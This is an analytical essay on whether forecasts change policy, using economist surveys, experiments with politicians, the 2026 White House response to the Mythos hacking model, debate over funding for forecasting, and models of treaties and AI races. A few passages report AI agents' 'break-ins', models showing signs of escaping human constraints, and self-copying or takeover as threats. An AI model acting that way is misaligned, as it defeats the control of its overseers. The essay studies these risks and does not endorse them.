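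Still, the method probably overstates the influence of values relative to forecasts. Asking whether the government should redistribute more income is nearly the same as asking whether it should pay higher welfare benefits, so the answers are bound to be related. An estimate of teenage job losses is only one of many facts that bear on the minimum wage, and an economist might support a higher minimum wage because of its effect on adults. Economists' forecasts of all the policy's effects might have predicted their opinions much better. It is also uncertain whether the estimates shape the opinions or the opinions shape the estimates, because economists who want a higher minimum wage may be more willing to believe studies that find few job losses.

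In a small experiment, half of the labour questionnaires put the factual questions before the policy questions, and the other half put them after. The order made no significant difference to the average answers, except that economists who had just made the factual estimates were less likely to support higher welfare benefits. So thinking about the facts first can change which policies people want, but it rarely did in this group.

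Gordon and Dahl found less sign of a divide over values. In *Views among Economists*, they report that economists' differences on important economic questions are idiosyncratic and don't split them into liberal and conservative camps. They also note that theories and estimates often conflict when research on a subject is new. Research on the economics of AI is new, so factual disagreement may explain more of the disputes over AI policy than it did of the 1996 dispute over the minimum wage.

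Another result from the 1996 survey gives some reason to doubt that leaders will defer to a shared forecast. The economists gave a range for each estimate that they were 95% sure contained the true value. For most questions, a large proportion of these ranges did not include the average of their colleagues' estimates.

### How central bankers vote

Unlike economists who fill in a questionnaire, the members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee have to set policy. Some are Bank officials and others come from outside. They vote regularly on interest rates and often disagree, even though they have the same inflation target and the same staff to advise them.

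A member of a central bank's rate-setting committee may vote for a higher rate because they think inflation is a bigger threat than the others do, or because they dislike inflation more. One vote isn't enough to tell which, but a long series of votes can be. A member who dislikes inflation more should favor the higher rate in nearly every split vote, while members who differ only in how they read the economy should change sides from one meeting to the next.

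Hansen, McMahon and Velasco Rivera (2014), in *Preferences or private assessments on a monetary policy committee?*, used the voting record to separate members' preferences from their assessments of the economy, and found that both affect how members vote. Bank officials assess the economy more precisely than outside members do, and they also prefer high rates more strongly. So if every member had assessed the economy the same way, the committee would have disagreed less but wouldn't always have been unanimous.

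How much disagreement would have remained depends on whether members vote strategically. A strategic member votes as if the others were evenly split, making their own vote decisive, and considers what that split would reveal about the economy. In *How Experts Decide* (2013), an earlier version of the study, Hansen and colleagues found that if members vote this way, their preferences differ very little, which would mean their disputes were almost entirely about facts.

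This is the best evidence so far for the funders' hopes, because it comes from people with power over policy. However, the committee is an unusually favourable case. The government sets the committee's goal, which removes most of the room for disputes about values, and members can easily reverse a mistaken vote on interest rates a few months later. Nobody has given Amodei, Huang and Trump a common target for the AI transition. If they accepted one, such as a maximum tolerable risk of catastrophe, forecasts of that risk could settle more of their disputes.

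The study also found that committees made better decisions by pooling what their members knew, although the benefit of each additional member fell quickly after the fifth.

### Telling people that AI is near

All of this evidence comes from comparing people who already held different beliefs. An experiment can change people's forecasts and test whether their policy preferences change too. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tried this in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, which UC Merced (2025) summarised. They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that AI capable of causing widespread job losses would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth read no forecast.

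In UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), people who read forecasts with earlier dates became slightly more worried, but their views on government safety nets didn't change significantly. This seems to be evidence against the idea that forecasts change policy preferences.

But the forecasts barely changed what people expected. ScienceBlog, which dates the survey to March 2024, reports that most participants kept their earlier views about when automation would affect their jobs. Researchers can't test whether shared beliefs lead people to want the same policies unless participants come to share those beliefs, and a short text about AI timelines didn't bring that about. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people ignore such forecasts than that their policy preferences don't depend on their beliefs.

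If the forecast of 2026 fully convinced 5% of its readers, and all of them switched from opposing a larger safety net to supporting it, support among all its readers would rise by five points. With about 610 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is roughly between five and six points. The researchers could therefore easily have missed the effect, even if everyone who believed the forecast had changed their mind about policy.

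Experiments could also try to change beliefs about AI's effects, which divided the economists more than its pace did. In June, Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered a plan for an experiment with 1,500 people, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*. Some would watch a video on how technology can replace workers, others one on how it can make workers more productive, and a third group one on an unrelated economics topic. All would then answer questions about jobs, redistribution and the regulation of AI. Shortly before the questions on taxing capital, half would also read that AI may raise the returns on assets that mostly belong to the wealthy. If the videos change what people expect but not which policies they want, that will be much stronger evidence against the funders' assumption than Menon and Zhang's result. The registry entry doesn't include any findings yet.

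The public's indifference is a poor guide to how leaders would respond. Survey participants have no reason to think hard about a date for advanced AI, since their answers have no consequences. A minister deciding whether to expand unemployment insurance has advisers to explain the forecast and check its source, and will take some of the blame if it proves right and the country is unprepared. Leaders could also respond less than the public, because they have made promises, have parties and shareholders to satisfy, and usually start with firmer opinions.

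Menon and Zhang's result suggests that leaders are likely to feel little pressure from voters to act on forecasts of job losses. If voters who hear that AI may soon take their jobs don't want the government to do anything new, a politician who acts on the same forecast can't expect much credit. Politicians might act anyway, and other researchers have tested this on politicians themselves.

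## Whether leaders change course when shown better evidence

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) tested whether research changes what politicians do. They ran the experiment in October and November 2016, when Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities brought newly elected mayors to Brasília for training. They randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors to invite to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter explained that in several trials the letters had persuaded more people to pay. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the town halls to ask whether they sent such letters.

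In the control group, 31.7% of municipalities sent letters. Attending the 45-minute session raised that figure by 10.3 percentage points. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came, about 334 in all, so the session led roughly 34 more municipalities to send letters. That is a good result for a short talk, but the estimate is imprecise. With a standard error of 5.3 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 points.

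In a separate experiment, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, guessed how much a preschool programme would raise test scores in their own town. They could then buy the result of a real study with lottery tickets for a trip to the United States, and on average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Officials who saw a result moved their guesses a little over a third of the way towards it, whereas the readers in Menon and Zhang's experiment mostly ignored what they read. The officials accepted disappointing results as readily as encouraging ones. About a quarter of them didn't change their guesses at all, but they had to round their answers, which would have hidden small changes.

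The officials gave large studies more weight than small ones, but the difference was much too small. One study had 11 times as many participants as another, and under a standard statistical model, officials should have given it 11 times as much weight relative to their own opinions, but they gave it less than twice as much. This is discouraging for forecasting tools because the best reason to trust them is a record over hundreds of questions, and leaders may be hardly more impressed by 500 scored forecasts than by 50.

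### Misreading a simple table

Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, gave Danish city councillors a harder test. They invited all 2,445 of the country's councillors, and 954 took part. Some of them saw these invented figures and had to say which school did better:

| | Satisfied parents | Dissatisfied parents |
|---|---|---|
| School A | 107 | 32 |
| School B | 47 | 9 |

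School B did better, with 84% of its parents satisfied against 77% at School A. A hurried reader may choose School A because 107 is the biggest number in the table. Among councillors who saw neutral labels, between 73% and 77% answered correctly, whatever their politics, on either this table or a similar one about road maintenance.

Other councillors saw the same numbers with the labels "public" and "private". Danish politicians argue constantly about whether private companies should provide public services, and the labels changed how well the councillors read the table. Between 84% and 98% answered correctly when the figures fitted their views, compared with 38% to 61% when the figures were most at odds with those views. The bias was about as large among 1,006 ordinary Danes.

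Baekgaard and colleagues expected more evidence to help. In a third experiment, councillors compared a public and a private provider of rehabilitation after surgery, using one, three or five lines of figures that all favoured the same provider. The gap in how often councillors identified the better provider, between those whose views fitted the figures and those whose views didn't, grew from 28 percentage points with one line to 50 with five. Most of the growth came from the first group, whose success rate rose from 77% to 92%, while the second group's hardly changed. The increase in the effect of prior views was statistically significant only when the private provider did better, so the safest reading is that more evidence didn't help councillors whose views conflicted with the figures.

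The councillors' answers might not have reflected bias, since a councillor who has seen many bad private clinics could reasonably doubt that this one is good. But the councillors were asked to judge from the table alone, so more lines in the table should have helped. A later study, *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, found that politicians resisted attempts to correct this kind of bias more than the public did.

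Even civil servants, whose job is to be impartial, can read the same figures less accurately when they concern a policy. In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) gave a similar puzzle to staff of the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development, as part of a survey with 2,878 participants. Among those told that the figures came from a trial of a skin cream, 65% read the table correctly. Among those told that the same figures came from a study of whether a higher minimum wage raises the incomes of the poor, only 45% did, which is worse than guessing.

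That 20-point drop probably exaggerates the bias. The minimum wage version was about local governments rather than patients in a trial, so it may have been harder to follow. A better measure is how the errors varied with people's politics. Staff who most wanted equal incomes were 6.3 points less likely than neutral colleagues to read the table correctly when it showed that the minimum wage hurt the poor. Staff who most favoured unequal incomes were 7.2 points less likely to read it correctly when it showed that the minimum wage helped. Politics made no difference to how people read the skin cream table.

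Some of the people who advise on the minimum wage would therefore misread the better economics that Friedman hoped would settle the dispute. The bias is six or seven points, so most of them would still read it as their neutral colleagues do. Another experiment suggested that discussing the evidence in a group may reduce some of these errors.

Wording also swayed the same staff. They had to choose between two treatments for a disease expected to infect 12,000 people. One would certainly save 4,000, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Only 22% chose the gamble. When the first treatment was described instead as one under which 8,000 people would die, 65% chose the gamble. Those deaths were not explicit in the original wording, which may account for part of the difference. A leader's appetite for risk, which earlier looked like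 a fixed trait, may therefore depend partly on whether a forecaster reports an 8% chance of catastrophe or a 92% chance of avoiding one.

### Tax letters and slowdowns

The Brazilian mayors learned from evidence, but the Danish councillors often didn't. One likely reason is that politicians weren't already committed to opposing tax reminders. Hjort and colleagues chose the letters partly because they were cheap, easy to introduce and not obviously political. The councillors were shown evidence about private companies' role in public services, a major dispute between Danish parties.

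The leaders also differed in what they stood to gain or lose. A mayor who is wrong about the letters loses tax revenue, while a councillor who misreads a table about an imaginary school loses nothing. For someone like Huang, concluding that AI was dangerous would hurt his company's sales if others concluded the same. None of the three experiments varied the stakes, however, so any account of the effect of the stakes is partly guesswork. Mayors who couldn't stand for re-election were about as likely as others to adopt the letters, which suggests that votes weren't the main motive, but the comparison was too small to show much.

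The tasks also differed. In Brazil, a presenter working with the mayors' own association told them what the research had found, while the Danes had to work it out from raw counts. Like the presenter, a forecasting tool gives leaders a conclusion, so they would have fewer chances to misread it, though they could still refuse to believe it.

A slowdown in frontier development is very unlike a tax letter. It is expensive, companies and governments already disagree about it, and some of the people who would have to agree to it would lose a great deal. Asking companies to let the government look at a model before release is much more like the letter. If the experiments are a guide, new evidence about AI should lead governments to adopt cheap policies such as early testing well before expensive ones. The American government received new evidence about AI in 2026.

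### Washington after Mythos

In the summer of 2025 Trump's administration was set on dominance in AI and dismissive of talk of catastrophe. Then Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model with unusual skill at hacking, and began releasing it in stages. Officials feared that someone would use it for damaging cyberattacks. One called it a "red flashing light", and urgent calls went on around the clock for days, according to Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026), which retells a *Wall Street Journal* report. The government's response over the next few weeks went back and forth:

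- **21 May.** Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, but called it off. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he said, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Sacks and other figures from the technology industry had reportedly phoned him, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*.
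- **2 June.** He signed after all. Susie Wiles, then his chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had pressed him to. The order encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days with their most advanced models before release.
- **Mid-June.** The government blocked Mythos over safety.
- **By 24 June.** Parts of the National Security Agency had lost access to Mythos 5 because of White House limits, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported.
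- **By 27 June.** The government was letting Anthropic supply some trusted American firms, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).
- **By 1 July.** The White House had cleared Mythos 5 and another Anthropic model, Fable 5, after a cyber review, according to Ticong (2026), in *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*.

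The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called the June order a marked change from Trump's largely hands-off approach, but the change was modest. The order is voluntary and rules out compulsory licensing of models, although some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already been submitting models for federal security tests, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

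It is also unclear how much Sacks's intervention changed the order. *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026) reports that earlier drafts asked for 90 days of early access. But *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed text as nearly identical to a draft that *Politico* published on 22 May, the day after the cancelled signing. Either officials had cut the 90 days before that draft leaked, or that cut was one of the few changes they made afterwards.

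The administration took a much stronger step in mid-June, when it stopped a company from supplying a model. Within the previous two weeks, it had signed an order that disclaimed any power to license models.

### Changed beliefs and changed interests

Officials seem to have acted both because they came to believe that AI was more dangerous and because they wanted to use Mythos themselves. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in early June, technology leaders in federal agencies were complaining that the White House had given them no clear direction on how to get Mythos and use it on their networks. A model that finds holes in other people's software can also find holes in the government's own, so early access would appeal even to an official who wasn't frightened of AI.

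The limits on Mythos are harder to explain that way, because a government that only wanted the model for itself would hardly have taken it away from parts of the NSA. The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic over whether the company was a supply chain risk, so hostility may have played a part. Trump has since dropped the view that it is a risk, saying that Anthropic responded "very quickly" and "responsibly", according to iTnews' *Trump no longer views Anthropic as national security threat*.

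Bessent is the clearest case of a changed belief. He worried that AI-enabled attacks could destabilise the banking system. A Treasury secretary wants stable banks whatever he thinks of AI, so his goals needn't have changed. He supported a new policy because he had learned of a new threat to something he already cared about, which is how Friedman thought policy disputes should end.

Others in the administration had the same evidence and drew a different conclusion. Sacks got the May signing cancelled. In September Trump was calling AI safety concerns a "HOAX" in public while his officials debated them in private, according to Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026). He rejected a coordinated slowdown because he thought America had to outpace China. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) described a divided team early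 that September. In October Trump's new "super intelligence" task force still had to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions", according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). Mythos seems to have had more effect on officials who would have to deal with an attack than on those whose main concern was the race with China.

The change also depended on particular people. Wiles had coordinated the White House's work on AI for eight months, and her departure left a gap that others had to fill, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*. A funder who spends years winning one official's trust in a forecasting tool could lose the benefit of that work as soon as the official leaves.

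The administration's actions fit the pattern of the experiments. The lasting policy was voluntary and cheap, like the tax letters. The block was expensive for Anthropic, but it lasted only a few weeks. The president wouldn't consider a slowdown even after the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July made officials more worried about losing control of AI.

### Whether demonstrations came before forecasts

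Forecasts of danger from AI came years before Mythos. Superforecasters and specialists had published forecasts from the 2022 tournament, and Amodei had given his 25% in September 2025. The American government remained hands-off until it saw what Mythos could do, then acted within weeks. The officials who spoke to the *Journal* named the model, not a forecast, as the trigger. The company heads called for slower development in September, also after a demonstration of sorts, the July break-ins. The sceptics of 2023 had expected that demonstrations would persuade them too.

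One reason may be that a demonstration requires less trust than a forecast. An official who doubts that Mythos can break into a computer can ask the NSA to try, but can't check Amodei's 25%.

Forecasts still played a part, however. Mythos hadn't caused an attack on the banks, so the officials were acting on their own prediction that somebody would soon use such a model for one. They may also have learned from years of warnings what to look for. In late June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI could speed up both cyberattacks and the defence against them. That warning is also a forecast, though not a numerical one.

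A forecasting tool could have helped at that point. Bessent would presumably have wanted to know the chance of a serious attack on an American bank within six months, and how much 30 days of early access would reduce it. Both are short-range questions, although the second needs a conditional forecast.

Waiting for a demonstration is a poor plan for the largest risks. Researchers can show that a model can hack without letting it bring down a bank, but they can't fully demonstrate an AI takeover without one happening. Partial demonstrations are possible, such as a model copying itself outside the laboratory, but leaders would need some kind of forecast to know how worried to be about them.

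### Beijing's warning

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten humanity's survival. The first warning refers to things models had already done, so here too the demonstrations seem to have come before the official alarm.

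It is hard to tell how much the essay reflects a change of mind. Beijing had proposed a world organisation for AI before Mythos, and a country that is behind has something to gain from persuading the country ahead to slow down. But a party journal is meant to persuade the party as well as foreigners, and telling Chinese officials that AI could end humanity would make little sense if the aim were to prepare them for a race. If Chinese leaders accepted limits on their own companies' models, and gave something up to do so, that would be much better evidence of a change of mind than an essay is.

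### The $100 million argument

If demonstrations change policy, funders might ask what their forecasting grants have achieved. Marcus Abramovitch thinks they have achieved nothing that anyone can point to. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), he estimates that effective altruists, who try to direct money and work to where they do most good, have put nearly $100 million into forecasting. He was once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction market Manifold, so he would gain standing if people thought forecasting was useful.

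Abramovitch compares forecasting to the blockchain, a tool whose enthusiasts look for problems it could solve. Donors who fund forecasting have also made grants with visible results, such as hundreds of millions of hens out of cages and about 200,000 lives saved from malaria. He knows of no comparable case in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision about something that matters. He argues that donors who make risky grants in the hope of a few big successes should stop when the successes don't come. He suspects that they continue because forecasting has become part of the community's culture. He also thinks it is fun, since moving a prediction market from 57% to 53% feels like improving the world.

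His total is a rough sum from grant records, and he corrected one item after the head of the Swift Centre, a forecasting group, replied that the group had never received millions. But the total is plausible, because Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund, which has since closed, gave out $15.9 million in 2025 alone, according to another reply.

Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, says much of the benefit of forecasting isn't public. He says the institute has informed decisions about AI companies' scaling policies, which set out the safeguards they will adopt as their models become more capable, and has advised senior American national security officials. He can't publish most of the details. The Swift Centre makes similar claims and says it is advising a British minister's team on a central piece of policy.

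Rosenberg gave one example that outsiders can partly check. The 2022 tournament's forecasters expected AI to master most existing tests within a few years, and progress on those tests turned out not to be a crux in the dispute over risk. Rosenberg says these findings helped persuade Coefficient Giving to ask researchers for better tests, and the grantmaker's public announcement cites the tournament. So a forecast seems to have influenced a decision, but one made by a funder of forecasting rather than by a company or a government.

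He also pointed out that reports for policymakers, including the *International AI Safety Report*, cite the institute's work. He thinks the fair comparison is with think tanks and publishers of public data, whose influence is also hard to trace. That defence is reasonable but weak, since he finds most evaluations of such organisations disappointing too. He concedes that forecasting's impact "has been far from the dream".

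### What outsiders can conclude

The lack of public successes is weaker evidence against forecasting if real successes often stay confidential. Suppose an outsider starts with a 50% estimate that the grants have improved important decisions. If they had, clear public evidence would have a 30% chance of appearing, because so much of the work is confidential. If they hadn't, something that looked like evidence would still have a 5% chance of appearing. Finding none should lower the outsider's estimate only to about 42%. But if real successes would become public 80% of the time, the estimate should fall to about 17%.

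For the institute's private advice to officials, 30% may be too high. For the whole field, nearer 80% seems right to me, because most of the money went on public platforms, tournaments and research. So Abramovitch's argument is stronger against the field as a whole than against Rosenberg's part of it. The Swift Centre's head partly agrees, and thinks funders have spent too much on platforms and research and too little on helping decision-makers use forecasts.

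Rosenberg's private examples deserve some weight, but not much. He is in a position to know, and people who advise security officials often can't talk about it, but he also runs an organisation that depends on grants. And a company may be "informed" by a forecast, in the sense that it reads the forecast and cites it in a meeting, and still do what it had already planned.

Forecasts can also influence decisions without improving them. Abramovitch replied that helping AI companies with their decisions was probably harmful, because it might help them move faster. Even if that is wrong, a company that relied on forecasters might have prepared its safeguards too late, because forecasters have often underestimated AI progress.

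A grantmaker at Founders Pledge, which advises donors, suggested that the benefits of forecasting may come from the work of making a forecast, such as finding the right question and bringing disagreements into the open, and not from its accuracy. The grantmaker, a superforecaster, knows of no important institution that would act differently on a forecast of 65% than on one of 63%. If the benefits do come from that work, a tool that gives leaders a finished number might remove the most useful part of forecasting.

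Funders could find out whether a forecast changed a decision without revealing secrets. They could ask an official to write down the decision before and after seeing the forecast, then let a trusted reviewer read both versions. Scaling policies are public documents, so a company could also say which forecast led it to change a safeguard. Neither method would show that the new decision was better.

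One of the researchers who replied to Abramovitch is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions. There are too few leaders of the AI transition to serve as the sample for such a trial. Hjort and colleagues studied 1,818 Brazilian mayors and could barely detect a ten-point effect. Randomising decisions instead of leaders would be more practical. An agency facing 400 similar choices could receive forecasts for 200 of them, chosen at random, which would give roughly the precision of the Brazilian study. That could show whether officials use forecasts in routine work, but not whether a president who calls the danger a hoax would accept a forecast of it.

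## Whether better forecasts can make a dispute worse

Some agreements hold only while the parties remain uncertain. A forecast that leaders believe can therefore do more damage than one they ignore, which wastes the funder's money.

Suppose leaders A and B, whose action thresholds are 0.1 and 5 percentage points, both expect a slowdown to cut the chance of catastrophe by 8 points, so they agree to slow down. Then a better tool forecasts a cut of 3 points. Both believe the new forecast, which is more accurate, but 3 points is below B's threshold, so B backs out. A and B now disagree about whether to slow down, even though they still agree about the facts.

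If leaders A and B know that a forecast is coming, they may even disagree about whether to wait for it. Suppose a catastrophe would be as bad as 1,000 slowdowns for A and 20 for B. Suppose also that the slowdown needs both leaders' support, and that the forecast is equally likely to be 3 points or 13.

| Expected gain | Slow down now | Wait for the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Leader A | 79 | 64.5 |
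| Leader B | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Slowing down now is worth 79 to A (8% of 1,000, minus the cost of 1) and 0.6 to B (8% of 20, minus 1). If they wait and the forecast is 13 points, slowing down is worth 129 to A and 1.6 to B. If the forecast is 3 points, B refuses and neither gets anything. Waiting is therefore slightly better for B and much worse for A. This gives A, the leader who fears AI more, a good reason to oppose a better measurement of the danger, even if A has no doubts about the tool's accuracy.

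Vague language can help sustain an agreement. Two ministers can sign a statement that calls the risk from AI "serious" even if one means 20% and the other means 1%. Once they have to give numbers, they may find it harder to sign another statement together.

### Learning who will win

In 1971 the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that true information, free to everybody, can leave everybody worse off. Suppose two farmers share a valley, and one of their farms will flood this year. The dry farm will earn $100,000 and the flooded one nothing. Both farmers would rather have $50,000 for certain than an even chance of $100,000 or nothing, so they would agree to split whatever the valley earns. But if a forecaster announces which farm will flood before they sign the agreement, the farmer whose land will stay dry has no reason to share. The forecast doesn't change the total harvest, but it stops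 the farmers from insuring each other.

The result depends on the farmers having no other use for the forecast. If the warning let the unlucky farmer save half the crop, the farmers would earn $150,000 in total, and the forecast might be worth having even without insurance. They would do best to sign the insurance agreement first and hear the forecast afterwards, because each would then get $75,000 whichever farm flooded.

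Treaty negotiators face a similar problem. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued in 1985 that people agree on rules more easily when they don't know how the rules will affect them personally. They called this ignorance the veil of uncertainty, and the political scientist Oran Young later applied the idea to environmental treaties. Na and Shin (1998) turned it into a model with three countries in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*. Finus and Pintassilgo set out that model in detail and extended it in a paper with the same title.

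Suppose three countries can each cut pollution, and every unit that any of them cuts benefits all three. The benefit per unit is 1 for one country, 2 for another and 3 for the last. Cutting *y* units costs a country *y*² / 2. Countries that sign a treaty choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, while a country outside the treaty chooses the cut that is best for itself.

If the countries negotiate before anyone knows which of them has which benefit, each expects a benefit of 2 per unit cut. Under a treaty of all three, each cuts 6 units and expects to gain 2 × 18 − 18 = 18. A country that stayed out would cut 2 units while the others cut 4 each, and would also expect to gain 2 × 10 − 2 = 18. The treaty holds only because Finus and Pintassilgo assume that an indifferent country joins.

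If they learn their benefits before negotiating, they face these gains:

| Benefit per unit | In a treaty of all three | Outside, while the others stay in | With no treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| 3 | 36 | 22.5 | 13.5 |
| Total | 54 | | 29 |

The country with the least to gain now stays out. The other two can't sustain a treaty by themselves, because the middle country would get 9.5 from it and 10 without it. So all three act alone, total cuts fall from 18 units to 6, and the countries' combined gain falls from 54 to 29. Na and Shin concluded that better science can have a negative social value in such talks, and that countries do better if they negotiate early.

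Better forecasts could also make it harder to reach a deal in an AI race. If America and China each thought they had an even chance of building superintelligence first, they might agree that whoever succeeded would share the benefits equally. If a trusted forecasting tool then put America's chance at 90%, America would demand better terms.

But it might get them without the deal collapsing. Racing puts both countries at risk, so an unequal division could still suit both, as in Fearon's example of the $100. The pollution treaty can also survive if the countries can pay one another. The country that gains 3 per unit could give 12 to the country that gains 1, leaving them with 24 and 12, and each would be better off than outside the treaty. Finus and Pintassilgo found that with such payments and at least ten countries, learning first is better, because countries that differ more have more to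 gain from dividing up the work efficiently. Similarly, A could pay B to accept the slowdown after a forecast of 3 points, since A gains 29 from the slowdown and B loses only 0.4.

The effect of learning also depends on what the countries learn. In Na and Shin's model, they already know how much they will benefit in total, and they learn how that benefit will be divided. Finus and Pintassilgo modeled the reverse case, in which all the countries benefit equally but don't know by how much. Learning then didn't change how many countries joined the treaty, and it helped the members choose the right cuts. On this evidence, a forecast of how dangerous AI is should harm negotiations less than a forecast of who will win the race.

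*Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Kolstad, 2003) is less reassuring about shared dangers, because in its model fewer countries may sign a treaty if they will learn how severe the danger is. Cutting emissions costs a country 1. Suppose one country's cut is worth 0.15 to every country if the damage from pollution is mild and 0.3 if it is severe, with even odds. If the countries will never find out which, five sign. If one of them left, the other four would stop cutting, because their cuts would be worth an expected 4 × 0.225 = 0.9 to each of them, less than the cost of 1. So none of the five leaves. If the countries will find out after signing, only four sign. Those four would still cut if the damage proved severe, because their cuts would then be worth 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 to each of them, so a fifth country can stay out and still benefit. With other numbers,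 learning makes the treaty larger.

Other work is just as divided. Kolstad and Ulph (2008), in *Learning and international environmental agreements*, found that learning generally reduces what a treaty can achieve. Fujita, in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, extended Na and Shin's model to any number of countries and found no significant difference between negotiating before and after learning. History gives some support to the view that learning helps countries agree. Kolstad cites Richard Cooper's study of treaties against the spread of disease, which countries signed only once they had largely settled how the diseases spread. When President Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 2001, he gave incomplete science as a reason, though the European Union acknowledged the same uncertainty and wanted to act anyway.

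### Racing when rivals can see each other

A forecast can also make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each team has a random ability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", so at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

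The number *μ* measures how much ability matters. At *μ* = 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as the whole distance between the weakest possible team and the strongest. At *μ* = 4, it gains a quarter of that distance. For two teams with an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | *μ* = 1 | *μ* = 2 | *μ* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even their own | 50% | 0% | 0% |
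| Only their own ability | 67% | 33% | 8% |
| Both teams' abilities | 67% | 42% | 23% |

The top row is the easiest to work out. Two teams in the dark each have an even chance of winning. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε* / *μ*, and each extra win is worth *s*. But it also adds *ε* to the risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

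*s* / *μ* = 1/2, which is the same as *s* = *μ* / 2.

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ* / 2, and it reaches zero at *μ* = 2.

When both teams can see each other's ability, the leader can choose a safety level only as high as its lead without risking being overtaken. With a lead of 0.1 it chooses a safety of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 it can be completely safe. If each team knows only its own ability, a strong team feels fairly secure and takes precautions, so the worst risks arise only when both teams are weak. Two teams are less often both weak than close in ability, so the bottom row, where teams can see each other, is the most dangerous once ability matters much.

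Less hostile rivals can benefit from knowing each other's ability. If enmity is 0.5 and *μ* is 1, the chance of disaster is 56% when each team knows only its own ability and 42% when both teams know both abilities. Adding teams usually raises the risk. If enmity is 1, *μ* is 2 and no team knows even its own ability, the chance of disaster is 60% with five teams and zero with two.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were close to the top row, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. AI companies now know much more, and the leading American companies are close together. A small lead that everyone can see is the worst case in the model. A tool that confirmed such a lead would change little, but one that correctly inferred what a rival was hiding could change more.

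The model leaves out luck, since the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck with a number they call decisiveness. At a decisiveness of 1, a team whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52% of the time. That rises to 65% at a decisiveness of 6 and 99% at 50.

Whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's abilities depends on how much luck decides the race. Two rivals who learn each other's abilities compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut corners on safety if they find they are close. When small leads matter little, the calming effect is stronger, and teams are safer knowing everyone's ability than knowing only their own. When small leads decide nearly everything, the dangerous effect can be stronger, as Armstrong and colleagues found. In the example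 that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the change comes at a decisiveness of 6, where decisiveness measures how much a small lead matters. Teams that don't even know their own ability are still at least as safe as teams that know only their own.

A good forecast of the rival's progress might have slowed two past weapons races. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, partly because Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning them out like sausages, so the United States built its own quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 such missiles, against 40 American ones. Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt to take the atomic bomb seriously, said after the war that he would have done nothing to support the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

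But a different forecast probably sped up the race for the bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ran from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the Americans had narrowed the range enough to predict accurately how long the work would take. They kept their results secret and spent more and more, until the project took 0.4% of American GDP in 1944. America had also entered the war by then, so the better estimates were not the only reason for the secrecy and spending.

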